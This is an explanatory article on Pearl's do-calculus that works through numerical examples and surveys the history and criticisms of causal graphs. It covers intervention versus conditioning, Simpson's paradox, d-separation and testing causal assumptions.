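# Pearl's do-calculus: telling intervention from conditioning in predictive models

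## Observing a variable and setting it

The do-calculus is a set of three rules for working out what an intervention would do, using a diagram of causes and effects together with data that need not come from an experiment. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, set it out in *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (1995). It is part of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies the effects of actions.

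A predictive model trained on hospital records or loan files estimates how likely an outcome is, given what someone has observed. This is written P(y | x), the probability that the outcome Y equals y among cases where X turned out to equal x. Restricting attention to those cases is called conditioning. A doctor or a government deciding what to do needs a different probability, P(y | do(x)), which is the probability that Y equals y if someone sets X to x from outside. Setting X this way is called an intervention. The two probabilities are sometimes equal, but they can differ so much that x appears harmful under one and beneficial under the other.

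### A treatment that looks harmful

Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease, half in a severe form (Z = 1) and half in a mild form (Z = 0). Doctors give a treatment (X = 1) to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones, perhaps because the severe cases seem to need it more. Among mild cases, 80% recover (Y = 1) without the treatment and 85% with it. Among severe cases, 30% recover without it and 50% with it.

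| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Severe illness | 200 of 400 recover (50%) | 30 of 100 recover (30%) |
| Mild illness | 85 of 100 recover (85%) | 320 of 400 recover (80%) |
| All patients | 285 of 500 recover (57%) | 350 of 500 recover (70%) |

An observer with no record of severity has only the bottom row, and can use its counts to calculate the conditional probability P(y | x) = P(x, y) / P(x). Of the 500 treated patients, 285 recovered, so P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.57. Of the 500 untreated patients, 350 recovered, so P(Y = 1 | X = 0) = 0.70. The recovery rate is therefore 13 percentage points lower among treated patients.

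Now suppose a health ministry orders the treatment for everyone. The order changes who gets treated and leaves the patients exactly as ill as they were, half of them severely. The expected recovery rates under a universal order and under a universal ban are

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.675

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.55

The treatment therefore raises the recovery rate by 12.5 percentage points. Both comparisons use the same four recovery rates but weight them differently. Conditioning on treatment weights the severe rate by 0.8, because four in five treated patients are severe cases (0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.57). The ministry's calculation weights it by 0.5, the share of severe cases in the population.

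Without treatment, the people whom doctors chose to treat would have recovered at a rate of 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.40. Treatment raised that to 0.57, a gain of 17 points. But the untreated group, mostly mild cases, recovered at a rate 30 points above 0.40, so the treated group's observed rate was still 13 points lower. Severity here is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables associated even if neither affects the other.

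Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Nielsen's *If correlation doesn't imply causation, then what does?* gives a real example, the US House of Representatives vote on the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Overall, 80% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats voted for it, but Democrats supported it at the higher rate among both Northern members (94% to 85%) and Southern members (7% to 0%). Of the 104 Southerners, 94 were Democrats, which lowered the party's overall rate. *The Effects of Interventions*, a textbook chapter by Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), works through a drug example with the same structure as the one above, but with the patient's sex in place of severity. The pooled figures for its 700 patients make the drug look harmful. Weighting the two sexes by their share of all patients gives recovery rates of 0.832 with the drug and 0.782 without.

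### What a trained predictor estimates

Suppose the hospital trains a model on these records to predict recovery from treatment status alone. Ordinary training (empirical risk minimisation) picks the model with the lowest average error on the training data. If the error is the squared distance between a forecast q and the outcome (1 or 0), the average error over treated patients is 0.57(1 − q)² + 0.43q², which is smallest at q = 0.57. Training therefore pushes the model towards P(y | x), and a flexible enough model with enough records will reach it.

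An insurer who wants to predict how many of next month's treated patients will recover should use 0.57, provided doctors go on choosing patients as before. The ministry should use 0.675, and collecting more records of the same kind will not bring the observed rate closer to that figure. The standard error of the recovery rate among the treated is about two percentage points with 1,000 patients and less than a tenth of a point with a million, but the rate being estimated is still 0.57.

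Pearl's 1995 paper begins with a farming example of this sort from the statistician William Cochran. Farmers fumigate soil to control eelworms and so raise their oat yields. They insist on choosing which plots to fumigate, and their choice depends on last year's eelworm population, which nobody measured. A comparison of fumigated and unfumigated plots is therefore biased, in Pearl's words, "regardless of sample size".

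Adding severity to the records is nearly enough in this example. A model that takes both X and Z as inputs learns the four cell rates in the table, which are the rates the ministry needs. Someone still has to decide to average them with weights P(z) instead of P(z | x), and that decision rests on a belief that severity influences treatment and not the reverse. If Z were a complication that the treatment causes, the effect would be the difference between 0.57 and 0.70, calculated from the same table without adjusting for Z.

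*Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) distinguishes associational concepts from causal ones. Associational concepts, such as correlation, regression and conditional independence, can be defined from the joint distribution of the observed variables, while causal concepts, such as effect, confounding and intervention, cannot. The laws of probability do not determine how a distribution will change when outside conditions change, so that information must come from causal assumptions. Pearl compares these assumptions to the priors in a Bayesian analysis, which also start out untested. The influence of priors usually shrinks as the sample grows, but the influence of causal assumptions does not.

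### Structural causal models and causal graphs

Pearl writes the missing assumptions as structural equations. Let x be the severity of a disease and y the severity of one of its symptoms, with y = βx + u, where u covers everything else that affects the symptom. Algebra allows this to be rearranged as x = (y − u)/β, which reads as if the symptom caused the disease. The equals sign in a structural equation therefore works like assignment in a computer program. The right-hand side determines the left-hand side, and the equation loses that meaning if it is rearranged.

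A structural causal model is a set of such equations, one per variable. Each gives its variable as a function of that variable's direct causes, or parents, and a random disturbance that stands for every influence the modeller has left out:

Vᵢ = fᵢ(paᵢ, Uᵢ)

Here paᵢ denotes the values of the parents of Vᵢ. For the treatment example, let U_Z, U_X and U_Y be independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let r(X, Z) be the recovery rate from the matching cell of the table. The model is then

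Z = 1 if U_Z < 0.5, otherwise 0

X = 1 if U_X < 0.2 + 0.6 Z, otherwise 0

Y = 1 if U_Y < r(X, Z), otherwise 0

Running these three lines many times will reproduce the table. Economists and social scientists had long used structural equations, mostly linear ones. Pearl's version lets the functions take any form and leaves the distributions of the disturbances unspecified.

The equations are causal because each is assumed to be autonomous, meaning that it represents a mechanism that would keep working as before if another mechanism changed. A new rule about who gets treated would change the second line but not the third. The disturbances also have causal meaning. Unlike regression residuals, which are what remains after the fit and are uncorrelated with the predictors by construction, disturbances consist of real influences, such as genes or income, and may be related to one another. In the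 1995 framework, if an omitted factor affects two variables, the modeller must include it as a variable, even if nobody can measure it.

The causal graph of a model has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and no directed cycles. In the treatment example, the arrows are Z → X, Z → Y and X → Y. Omitting an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one, because it rules out any direct influence, while an arrow allows an influence of any strength, including zero. The graph leaves out the model's numbers, but much causal reasoning doesn't need them.

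### The do-operator

To represent the intervention do(x), delete the equation for X from the model, write X = x in its place, and keep everything else. For a universal treatment order the example becomes

Z = 1 if U_Z < 0.5, otherwise 0

X = 1

Y = 1 if U_Y < r(1, Z), otherwise 0

P(y | do(x)) is defined as the probability of y in this altered model. On the graph, the arrows into X disappear and the arrows out of X stay. Severity no longer affects who gets treated, but severity and treatment both still affect recovery.

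Pearl, Glymour and Jewell explain that intervening on a variable changes the system, while conditioning on it changes only which cases one looks at. Their example is the correlation between ice cream sales and violent crime, which both rise in hot weather. Someone who sees that ice cream sales are low today can reasonably expect less crime, because it is probably cold. Shutting every ice cream shop in town would also lower sales, but it would give no reason to expect less crime. The closure cuts the arrow from temperature to sales, so sales no longer have any connection with crime.

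Pearl's 2009 survey shows that observing X and setting it give the same answer in the graph Z → X → Y with independent disturbances. The outcome equation is Y = f(X, U_Y), so setting X to x gives an average outcome of E[f(x, U_Y)], while observing X = x gives E[f(x, U_Y) | X = x]. These are equal because U_Y, which represents the other influences on Y, is independent of X. That independence fails in the treatment example because severity also influences recovery, and learning that a patient received treatment reveals a good deal about severity.

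A randomised trial makes the step valid. If a coin toss decides who gets treated, the second line of the model becomes "X = 1 if U_X < 0.5". This removes the arrow from Z to X, as the do-operator does. Half of the treated are then severe cases, and simple counting gives recovery rates of 0.675 and 0.55.

The operator do(x) is an idealisation because it changes X and changes nothing else directly. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell call this a tacit assumption and point out that people who take a drug against their religious objections might respond differently from people who simply receive it. A ministry's order could also fill the wards and lower every recovery rate in the table. In *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, Pearl (2014) replies to economists who raised this worry that they should then ask about the actual policy I, including its side effects, and compute P(y | do(I)).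 This answer is formally complete, but whoever poses the question must still know the side effects in advance, which is the hard part.

### The truncated factorisation

There is a shortcut that avoids rewriting equations. When the graph has no cycles and the disturbances are independent, the joint distribution of all the variables splits into a product with one factor for each variable given its parents:

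P(v₁, …, vₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(vᵢ | paᵢ)

An intervention on X replaces the mechanism that produces X and no other. So the factor for X drops out, and every remaining factor keeps its old value, with X fixed at x wherever it appears:

P(all other variables | do(x)) = ∏ P(vᵢ | paᵢ), over every Vᵢ except X

This is the truncated factorisation. In the treatment example the full product is P(z) P(x | z) P(y | x, z). Dropping the middle factor leaves P(z) P(y | x, z), and adding up over the two values of Z gives

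P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z) P(y | x, z)

which is the ministry's calculation: 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.675 for treatment, and 0.55 without. Conditioning would have used P(z | x) where this formula has P(z).

Dropping a factor is the same as dividing by it, so P(z, y | do(x)) = P(x, y, z) / P(x | z). In the table, treated severe patients who recovered make up 0.20 of everyone, and treated mild patients who recovered make up 0.085. Dividing the first by 0.8 and the second by 0.2 gives 0.25 and 0.425, which again add up to 0.675. Dividing by 0.2 counts each treated mild patient five times, because only one mild patient in five got the treatment. If doctors had never treated a mild case, P(X = 1 | Z = 0) would be zero, and the method would fail because the records would contain no data on how such patients respond to treatment.

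With more variables the recipe stays the same. Pearl's survey takes a graph with three covariates, in which the joint distribution is

P(z₁) P(z₂) P(z₃ | z₁, z₂) P(x | z₁, z₃) P(y | z₂, z₃, x)

To find the effect of setting X, the analyst removes the factor P(x | z₁, z₃) from the joint distribution and sums over the covariates. The analyst doesn't need to check whether each covariate is a confounder, because the graph already determines this. For a policy that sets several variables at once, the analyst removes the factor for each one.

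The House vote is a rougher test. About 75% of the members in Nielsen's figures were Northern. Weighting each region by its share of the House gives support of about 73% if every member were a Democrat and 64% if every member were a Republican, which reverses the raw gap of 61% for Democrats and 80% for Republicans. The formula can be applied to any table with three columns, whether or not the assumed causal graph is right. Its results here estimate the effect of party only if region is the sole common cause of party and vote, which is hard to believe, and the Southern Republican rate comes from ten people. It is also unclear what it would mean to set a legislator's party.

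It also requires data on the parents of X. In the twentieth-century dispute over smoking and lung cancer, which Nielsen retells, the statistician Ronald Fisher and others suggested that a hidden factor, perhaps genetic, might cause both the craving for nicotine and the cancer. In a graph of that hypothesis, the factor to strike out is P(smoking | gene), but nobody had measured the gene. The three rules of the do-calculus are for cases like this, where some of the causes are missing from the data.

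### How information travels along a graph

Conditioning on severity corrected the comparison in the treatment example, but conditioning on some other variable could have biased a sound one. The arrows in the graph determine which happens, and d-separation (the d stands for "directional") is the test for it. The test applies to paths, which are sequences of connected arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A path carries association from one end to the other unless something along the way blocks it.

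In a chain, A → B → C, A affects C through B. Suppose smoking deposits tar in the lungs, tar causes cancer, and smoking and cancer have no other link. Smoking and cancer are then associated, but conditioning on tar blocks the chain, so among people with the same amount of tar, knowing who smokes does not further help predict cancer.

In a fork, A ← B → C, B is a common cause of A and C. For example, temperature affects both ice cream sales and crime. Nielsen's example is two siblings' genomes, which resemble each other because the siblings share parents, although neither sibling's genes influence the other's. A and C are associated, but conditioning on B removes the association, so ice cream sales don't help predict crime among days with the same temperature.

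A collider, A → B ← C, behaves the opposite way. The causes A and C have no association until we condition on their common effect, B. For example, if two fair coins are tossed separately, neither outcome is evidence about the other. Once a truthful witness reports that at least one came up tails, three equally likely outcomes remain, and the first coin is tails in two of them. If the second coin turns out to be heads, the first must be tails. If the second is tails, the chance that the first is tails falls from two thirds to one half. The coins still don't influence each other. They are associated because the report rules out two heads, so if one coin doesn't account for the report, the other must.

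Pearl calls this Berkson's paradox, after the statistician who described it in 1946. Nielsen repeats Pearl's example of a graduate music school that admits applicants who have either high grades or exceptional musical gifts. Even if grades and gifts are unrelated among applicants, they will tend to be negatively correlated among students, because any student who lacks one must have the other. An analyst can make this mistake without choosing to condition on anything, because the school's records contain only people it admitted. A model trained on those records will predict lower grades for gifted musicians. Controlling for every variable in a data set, on the theory that more control is safer, can cause a similar problem.

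Conditioning on an effect of a collider also opens the path, because the effect carries information about the collider. For example, the witness's report is an effect of how the coins landed, so hearing it opens the path.

A set of variables S blocks a path if the path contains a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in S, or a collider that is not in S and has no descendants in S. If S blocks every path between A and C, then S d-separates them, and A and C are independent given S in every distribution that a model with that graph can generate. If S leaves a path unblocked, A and C are usually dependent given S, but not always, because influences along different paths can cancel.

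In the treatment graph, two paths connect X and Y: the arrow X → Y, which is the effect the ministry wants to know, and the fork X ← Z → Y. Conditioning on X alone picks up association along both paths. Comparing patients of equal severity (Z) blocks the fork, and intervening on X also blocks it by removing the arrow from Z to X. This is why averaging the within-severity rates recovers the result an experiment would have given.

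### Where the idea came from

Sewall Wright, an American geneticist, was the first to combine causal diagrams with statistics. Dong (2024), in *Wright's path analysis*, dates the invention to 1918 and describes how Wright applied it in 1920 to the coat patterns of guinea pigs. Wright wanted to know how much heredity mattered compared with environment. A correlation could not separate the two, because it gives only the "resultant of all connecting paths of influence". He drew arrows from causes to effects, attached a coefficient to each, and wrote the correlation between any two variables as the sum of the products of the coefficients along each path connecting them. He took some coefficients from Mendel's laws and solved for the rest. In guinea pigs that mated at random, heredity accounted for 42.2% of the variation, irregularities of development for 57.5%, and the environment that litter-mates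 share for almost none.

Statisticians took little notice of the diagrams for decades. A common explanation is the influence of Karl Pearson, who regarded causation as just perfect correlation. Dong thinks this is only part of the explanation, and argues that the diagrams were also unfamiliar, that nobody had yet shown rigorously what they could do, and that statisticians had not yet learned to think in terms of models.

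The distinction between observing a variable and setting it came into economics during the Second World War. *The “Meteorological” and the “Engineering” Type of Econometric Inference* (Bjerkholt, 2010) quotes a 1941 funding request by the economist Jakob Marschak. Marschak called predicting events that nobody controls a "meteorological" problem and estimating what a government policy would do an "engineering" problem. He warned that the regression coefficients relevant to the two problems often differ numerically. He wanted the money to hire the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo, whom he considered one of the few people who understood the difference.

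Haavelmo's paper of 1943 gave the point a mathematical form. It begins with two variables that influence each other, so that, unlike the graphs above, this one has a cycle:

Y = aX + ε₁

X = bY + ε₂

Suppose Y = aX + ε₁ and X = bY + ε₂, where the errors are independent and have variances σ₁² and σ₂². Haavelmo showed that a forecaster who only observes X should predict Y with the slope (bσ₁² + aσ₂²) / (b²σ₁² + σ₂²), which in general is not a. With a = 0.5, b = −1 and both variances equal to 1, this slope is −0.25. A government that sets X should instead use 0.5, because the second equation no longer holds once the government controls X, and each unit of X then raises Y by a.

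Haavelmo himself kept all the equations when he represented a policy. To hold national income at a chosen level, he added a term for government spending that adjusts as much as necessary. According to Pearl in the Haavelmo article, Wold and Strotz (1960) turned this into "wiping out" the equation altogether in *Recursive vs. Nonrecursive Systems*. Their stated aim was to say when a parameter in a system of simultaneous linear equations has a causal interpretation, which is more limited than a general theory of intervention.

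In 1993 the philosophers Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines, and separately Pearl, translated the method into graphs, where wiping out an equation becomes deleting the arrows into a variable. Pearl notes in the 1995 paper that the truncated factorisation can also be obtained from a formula that the epidemiologist James Robins published in 1986, and from Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines's Manipulation Theorem. The three philosophers reported that the statistician Stephen Fienberg had independently conjectured the theorem in a seminar in 1991.

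The 1995 paper added a calculus, a set of rules for transforming one expression about interventions into another until, where possible, only ordinary probabilities remain. Its notation for an intervention was set(X = x), or a small check mark over the x. The more familiar do(x) is slightly older. Machine Learning Subwiki's *Do operator* reproduces a footnote from Pearl's book *Causality* that traces do(x) to a 1992 paper by Goldszmidt and Pearl.

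## Drawing the causal graph and checking what it assumes

The do-calculus starts from a causal graph, and drawing the graph requires knowledge that the data do not contain. Let U₁ and U₂ be fair coins, each landing 0 or 1, and consider two models of a treatment X and a recovery Y.

Model A: X = U₁ and Y = U₂.

In Model B, X is 1 if the coins match and 0 otherwise. Y is 1 if U₁ = 1 or if X and U₂ both equal 1, and 0 otherwise.

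| Coins U₁, U₂ | Model A: X, Y | Model B: X, Y | Model B with X set to 1: Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |

In both models the four combinations of treatment X and recovery Y are equally likely, so treatment looks unrelated to recovery. In model A it is unrelated, and treating everyone leaves the recovery rate at 1/2. In model B, treating everyone raises the rate from 1/2 to 3/4. Collecting more patient records would not help an analyst choose between the models, because both generate the same distribution of records.

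### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

The two models come from *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020), which proves that this situation is normal. The paper sorts questions into three layers. Associational questions are about P(y | x), and interventional questions are about P(y | do(x)). Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a case that turned out otherwise, such as whether a patient who took a drug and died would have lived without it. For a given model, a higher layer collapses into a lower one if every model that matches the given model on the lower layer also matches it on the higher one. By the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, the layers almost never collapse.

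"Almost never" here means that a model drawn at random from any smooth probability distribution over models has zero probability of showing a collapse. Exceptions still exist. For example, if X is a coin flip and Y copies X, experiments are enough to answer every counterfactual question about the two.

The exceptions only affect the step from interventions to counterfactuals. The step from observing to intervening has no exceptions, because every model has a rival with the same joint distribution and different effects. If some variables in the model depend on others, the rival can have a single hidden variable that drives all of them, with none affecting any other. If no variable depends on another, the rival contains an effect that doesn't show in the joint distribution, as model B does.

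The proof covers models without cycles. It implies that an analyst with only observational data needs some further assumption to draw causal conclusions, and a causal graph is one way to write such assumptions down. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against taking the proof to mean that causal inference is impossible.

### How to draw the graph

Given the equations of a structural causal model, the graph takes three steps:

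1. Draw a point for every variable in the data.
2. Draw an arrow from A to B if A appears in the equation for B.
3. Draw a two-headed arc between A and B if their disturbances are correlated or have a source in common.

In practice nobody has the equations, so the modeller asks whether one variable in each pair directly influences the other, and whether something unmeasured influences both. Pearl counts this as a strength of graphs, since every unconnected pair is a reminder to check for an overlooked arrow or arc.

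The arc represents association that doesn't come from either variable influencing the other. Suppose someone rolls two dice and records only their sum X and their difference Y. A sum of 2 means that both dice show 1, so P(Y = 0 | X = 2) = 1. But misreporting the sum as 2 doesn't change the dice, so P(Y = 0 | do(X = 2)) stays at 1/6. The right graph has an arc between X and Y and no arrow. In the hospital example, if nobody records severity, the graph needs both an arrow and an arc between treatment and recovery.

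A causal graph helps only through the arrows and arcs it leaves out. A missing arrow rules out a direct influence, and a missing arc rules out an unmeasured common cause. Drawing in every arrow and arc is safe but nearly useless. Bareinboim and colleagues construct two models with the same joint distribution and the same graph, which has both an arrow from X to Y and an arc between them, yet P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 5/8 in one model and 1/4 in the other.

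### The missing arrows in the fumigation example

Pearl's graph for Cochran's fumigation problem has seven variables. They are the fumigant X, the oat yield Y, the eelworm population last year (Z₀), before treatment (Z₁), after treatment (Z₂) and at the end of the season (Z₃), and the population of birds and other predators (B). Nobody measured Z₀ or B. The arrows are

Z₀ → X, Z₀ → Z₁, Z₀ → B

X → Z₂, Z₁ → Z₂

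Z₂ → Z₃, B → Z₃

X → Y, Z₂ → Y, Z₃ → Y

The seven variables make 21 pairs. Ten pairs have an arrow, and the missing arrow in each of the other eleven represents a claim about farming. Z₁ has no arrow to Y because the investigator believes that eelworms present before treatment harm the oats only through the eelworms present later. X has no arrow to Z₃ because the fumigant works for a short time and shouldn't affect how the surviving eelworms multiply. B has no arrow to Y because the graph assumes that the predators can affect the oats only through the eelworms.

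With this graph, data on the five measured variables are enough to determine the total effect of fumigation on yield. That result depends on which arrows the graph leaves out. Birds also eat grain, and if they affect the yield directly, last year's eelworms influence both the farmers' choice and the yield along a path where nothing was measured. X and Y are then joined by an arc as well as an arrow, and Pearl shows that the data cannot determine the effect of X on Y in any graph with that pattern. The effect also becomes impossible to determine if the fumigant lingers in the soil, because this adds an arrow from X to Z₃, two variables that already share the unmeasured influence of Z₀.

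### The causal Markov condition

The method relies on several general assumptions in addition to the claims specific to each graph. *Biometrika* published Pearl's 1995 paper with comments by other researchers and a rejoinder, and many of the standard objections already appear in that exchange.

The causal Markov condition is that each variable is independent of its non-descendants, given its parents. A variable's descendants are everything it affects, directly or through other variables. In a model without cycles, the condition holds whenever the disturbances are independent. Stephen Fienberg, Clark Glymour and Peter Spirtes wrote in their comment that all three rules of the do-calculus follow from this condition alone, if an intervention is represented as conditioning on an added "policy" variable.

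An unmeasured common cause breaks the condition. David Cox and Nanny Wermuth wrote that doubts about such causes make epidemiologists, "wisely in our view", slow to call a risk factor a cause. The standard remedy is to draw a two-headed arc between the variables that share the unmeasured cause. A weaker version of the condition then holds. Each variable is independent of its other non-descendants given its parents, the earlier variables connected to it by a chain of arcs, and the parents of those variables.

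The modeller still has to know where the arcs belong. Pearl used a graph in which smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs, and a hidden gene may affect both smoking and cancer. The paper mentioned one assumption, that smoking has no other route to cancer. Guido Imbens and Donald Rubin objected that there were others. For example, smokers may be more likely to live in cities, where pollution also puts tar in their lungs. Pearl replied that the graph plainly shows this assumption as the missing arc between smoking and tar, and apologised for spelling out only one of the graph's six assumptions. Pearl was right about the graph, but the exchange suggests that even an expert can include an assumption in a graph without pointing it out to readers.

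### Modularity

To predict an intervention, the modeller also relies on the autonomy of mechanisms described earlier. In terms of probabilities, setting X must not change how any other variable depends on its parents:

P(vᵢ | do(x), paᵢ) = P(vᵢ | paᵢ)

Bareinboim and colleagues point out that modularity does not follow from the Markov condition, which concerns independence within a single distribution and does not compare distributions.

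The philosopher Nancy Cartwright criticised the do-operator on this ground in *Hunting Causes and Using Them*. As Pearl (2018) reports her argument in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, it resembles the economists' worry about side effects: people who evaluate a policy want to know what the real policy would do, including any changes nobody foresaw.

Pearl's first answer is the one the economists received, that the model should include the side effects. His second is that researchers often want to know about the ideal intervention even when nobody can perform it. A government can't simply stop people smoking, but it can ban cigarette advertising. The ban's effect depends on how people in a particular society respond to advertisements, while the effect of smoking on cancer is a more stable biological fact that helps in judging many policies. If smoking had no effect on cancer, researchers would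 know without a separate study that cigarette taxes wouldn't reduce cancer.

The statistician David Freedman raised a related objection in 1995, calling it a "tall order" to assume that the disturbances stay the same under intervention. Pearl agreed that this was a problem for practical interventions, but not for hypothetical ones, where the other mechanisms stay fixed by definition. The risk therefore lies in applying the definition, because a ministry has to judge whether its order resembles do(x) closely enough. Pearl also granted that causal theories can't help with an intervention that disrupts every mechanism in ways the modeller doesn't know.

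### Well-defined interventions

Some variables are hard to imagine setting. Cox and Wermuth asked what it would mean to set a patient's diastolic blood pressure, the lower figure in a reading. They wrote that one would presumably have to set the systolic pressure too, and that the causal relation of many biochemical variables to blood pressure is unclear.

*Does obesity shorten life?* (Hernán and Taubman, 2008) raises this worry as an objection to studies that link body mass index (BMI) to mortality. These studies do not specify which interventions on BMI they compare. Diet and exercise might bring the same person to the same BMI but lead to different risks of death. If so, that person's risk of death at that BMI has no single value. Hernán gives the effect of obesity on mortality as an example of a causal question that people take for granted but that is not a good scientific question.

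Pearl replies that do(obesity = x) stands for a "virtual intervention" in which nature sets obesity to x and leaves everything else intact, including the processes that respond to obesity. It was never meant to depend on how obesity is changed. He adds that Hernán and Taubman's criterion would rule out too much. Drugs, exercise and salt change blood pressure in different ways, so under their criterion blood pressure would have no well-defined effect on any organ, and it would be hard to explain why doctors measure it. Similarly, no one can change the pressure of a gas without changing its volume, temperature or amount, yet it makes sense to ask how tyre pressure affects the ride.

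VanderWeele (2018) takes a position in between. A hypothetical intervention is well defined if natural laws, applied to a fully described world in which X equals x, determine the outcome or at least its probabilities. It becomes ambiguous when the description of that world leaves out too much. *Well-defined interventions and causal variable choice* presents the requirement as a rule for choosing variables, under which X is suitable for study only if well-defined interventions on it exist. The paper also notes much debate over which interventions qualify.

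The two sides are closer on obesity than they sound. Pearl agrees that BMI is a coarse proxy and that a list of bodily characteristics should replace it. Once the list is detailed enough to capture whatever affects mortality, it no longer matters how a person came to have those characteristics. But a study that has only BMI cannot estimate the effect of that list, and a city deciding whether to ban large sugary drinks needs to know the effect of the ban. Hernán and Taubman have the stronger case on the practical question, though their argument does not show that obesity has no effects.

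Freedman raised a similar difficulty about age and sex in 1995. Pearl answers that nothing else in the model causes them, so there is no equation to delete, and P(y | do(x)) equals P(y | x). He adds that in a discrimination case, the employer's awareness of the applicant's sex is usually what matters, and someone could change that awareness by editing the application.

### No cycles

In many real systems, a variable affects itself through other variables, as price does through demand. Haavelmo's pair of equations is the only example so far with such feedback. Deleting an equation still makes sense in these systems, but Pearl noted in 1995 that the remaining equations must still settle to a stable solution and that d-separation must be extended to graphs with cycles.

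Boeken and Mooij (2026), in *Causal Graphs, Markov Properties and Do-calculus for Stochastic Differential Equations*, prove a version of do-calculus for stochastic differential equations, which describe how a quantity changes from moment to moment given the current state of the system and random noise. Each node in their graph represents the whole path of a variable over time, and an intervention fixes that path. The graph may contain cycles, provided that for any subset of the variables, the equations have exactly one solution once the paths of the other variables and the noise are given. This holds if the rates of change do not respond too steeply to the variables and variables in the same cycle never affect each other instantly.

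The running example is the repressilator, a gene circuit in the bacterium *E. coli*. Three genes form a ring in which the protein from lacI suppresses tetR, the protein from tetR suppresses cI, and the protein from cI suppresses lacI. Knocking out lacI means fixing its messenger RNA at zero. In the simulation, tetR then rises to high levels and strongly suppresses cI.

The theorem replaces d-separation with a stricter test, σ-separation. Conditioning on the middle variable of a chain or fork blocks the path only if that variable points along the path to a variable outside its own feedback loop. The tetR protein also suppresses a fourth gene, GFP, which lies outside the ring. Conditioning on the tetR protein's trajectory therefore separates the lacI protein from the GFP protein. Inside the ring, conditioning on messenger RNA does not σ-separate the lacI protein from the tetR protein, although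 it does d-separate them.

The stricter test allows fewer steps, so analysts would prefer to use d-separation. For systems with a simple kind of noise, Boeken and Mooij prove that d-separation still implies independence, but the d-separation version of the do-calculus remains a conjecture. They also caution that some interventions can be written down but have no realistic counterpart. For example, atoms are conserved in a chemical reaction, so fixing both their inflow and outflow may be physically impossible.

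### What can be tested

Freedman agreed that Pearl had stated the assumptions behind causal inference clearly, but objected that "validation of causal models remains an unresolved problem". Pearl had already conceded in the paper that the causal assumptions in a graph "cannot usually be tested in observational studies".

In the rejoinder, Pearl argued that scientists cannot re-test everything in every study, so they need a way to use the result of one study as an assumption in the next. In his example, Cameron and Pauling gave vitamin C to patients with advanced cancer in 1976, compared them with untreated patients, and reported strong evidence of longer survival. A randomised trial by Moertel and colleagues in 1985 found no such benefit. Researchers who later study cancer patients can therefore leave the arrow from vitamin C to survival out of their graphs.

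Paul Rosenbaum had cited the same two studies as an argument against graphs, saying that both have the same diagram but only the trial gave the right answer. Pearl replied that the 1976 study needs an arc between treatment and survival. But Cameron and Pauling believed that their groups were close to random samples, so they would presumably have left the arc out. Drawing a graph would have opened that belief to criticism but would not have corrected it.

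An analyst can detect some errors in a graph by checking whether the data show the conditional independencies it implies. In the fumigation graph, the parents of the yield are X, Z₂ and Z₃. So among plots with the same fumigation and the same eelworm counts after treatment and at the end of the season, the count before treatment should not help to predict yield. If birds eat the oats, the count before treatment generally will help, because it carries information about last year's eelworms and hence about the birds. This kind of test would not detect a lingering fumigant, because X and Z₃ are associated anyway, and adding an arrow between them removes none of the independencies that the graph implies for the measured variables. The analyst has to rely on knowledge of the chemical to justify leaving that arrow out.

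For a trial of the drug clofibrate, Rosenbaum proposed a graph in which assignment affects the amount consumed and the amount consumed affects survival. Pearl rejected the graph using an independence it implies. Among patients assigned the drug, 15% of those who took it as instructed died within five years, against 25% of those who did not. The placebo group had a similar gap, 15% against 28%, so the gap in the drug group doesn't show that the drug helped. Patients who take their pills evidently differ from those who don't in ways that affect survival, so the graph needs an arc between consumption and survival.

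In trials like this, assignment is an instrumental variable if it is random and affects the outcome only through the treatment people take. Pearl notes that data can sometimes refute these assumptions. Suppose 70% of the people assigned to treatment take it and recover, while 40% of those assigned to the control group obtain the treatment and do not recover. If both assumptions hold, then if everyone were treated, at least 70% would recover and at least 40% would not. No one can belong to both groups, but the shares add up to 110%, so at least one assumption is false.

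Passing such tests is weaker evidence for a graph than failing them is against it, because other graphs may pass too. Rosenbaum recommended Ronald Fisher's advice to "make your theories elaborate", which means deriving as many different predictions as possible from a causal hypothesis and checking each one. It also helps to ask how wrong an assumption would have to be to overturn the conclusion. Rosenbaum noted that the conclusion that heavy smoking causes lung cancer holds even under large departures from the assumption that smokers and non-smokers are otherwise comparable.

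### Learning the graph from data

We can only partly infer a graph from the independencies in the data. Suppose X, Z and Y are switches in a chain X → Z → Y, where X is on half the time and each later switch copies the one before it with a 10% error rate. The reversed chain Y → Z → X, with Y on half the time and the same error rates, produces exactly the same joint distribution. Both graphs imply that X and Y are independent given Z, and neither implies any other independence. But turning X on gives P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 in the first chain and 0.5 in the reversed one. Bareinboim and colleagues use a general form of this example to show that a distribution and its independencies do not determine the effects of interventions.

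A collider, X → Z ← Y, is easier to recognise because X and Y are independent until you condition on Z. Algorithms can often use patterns like these to recover parts of a graph, leaving the other arrows without a direction.

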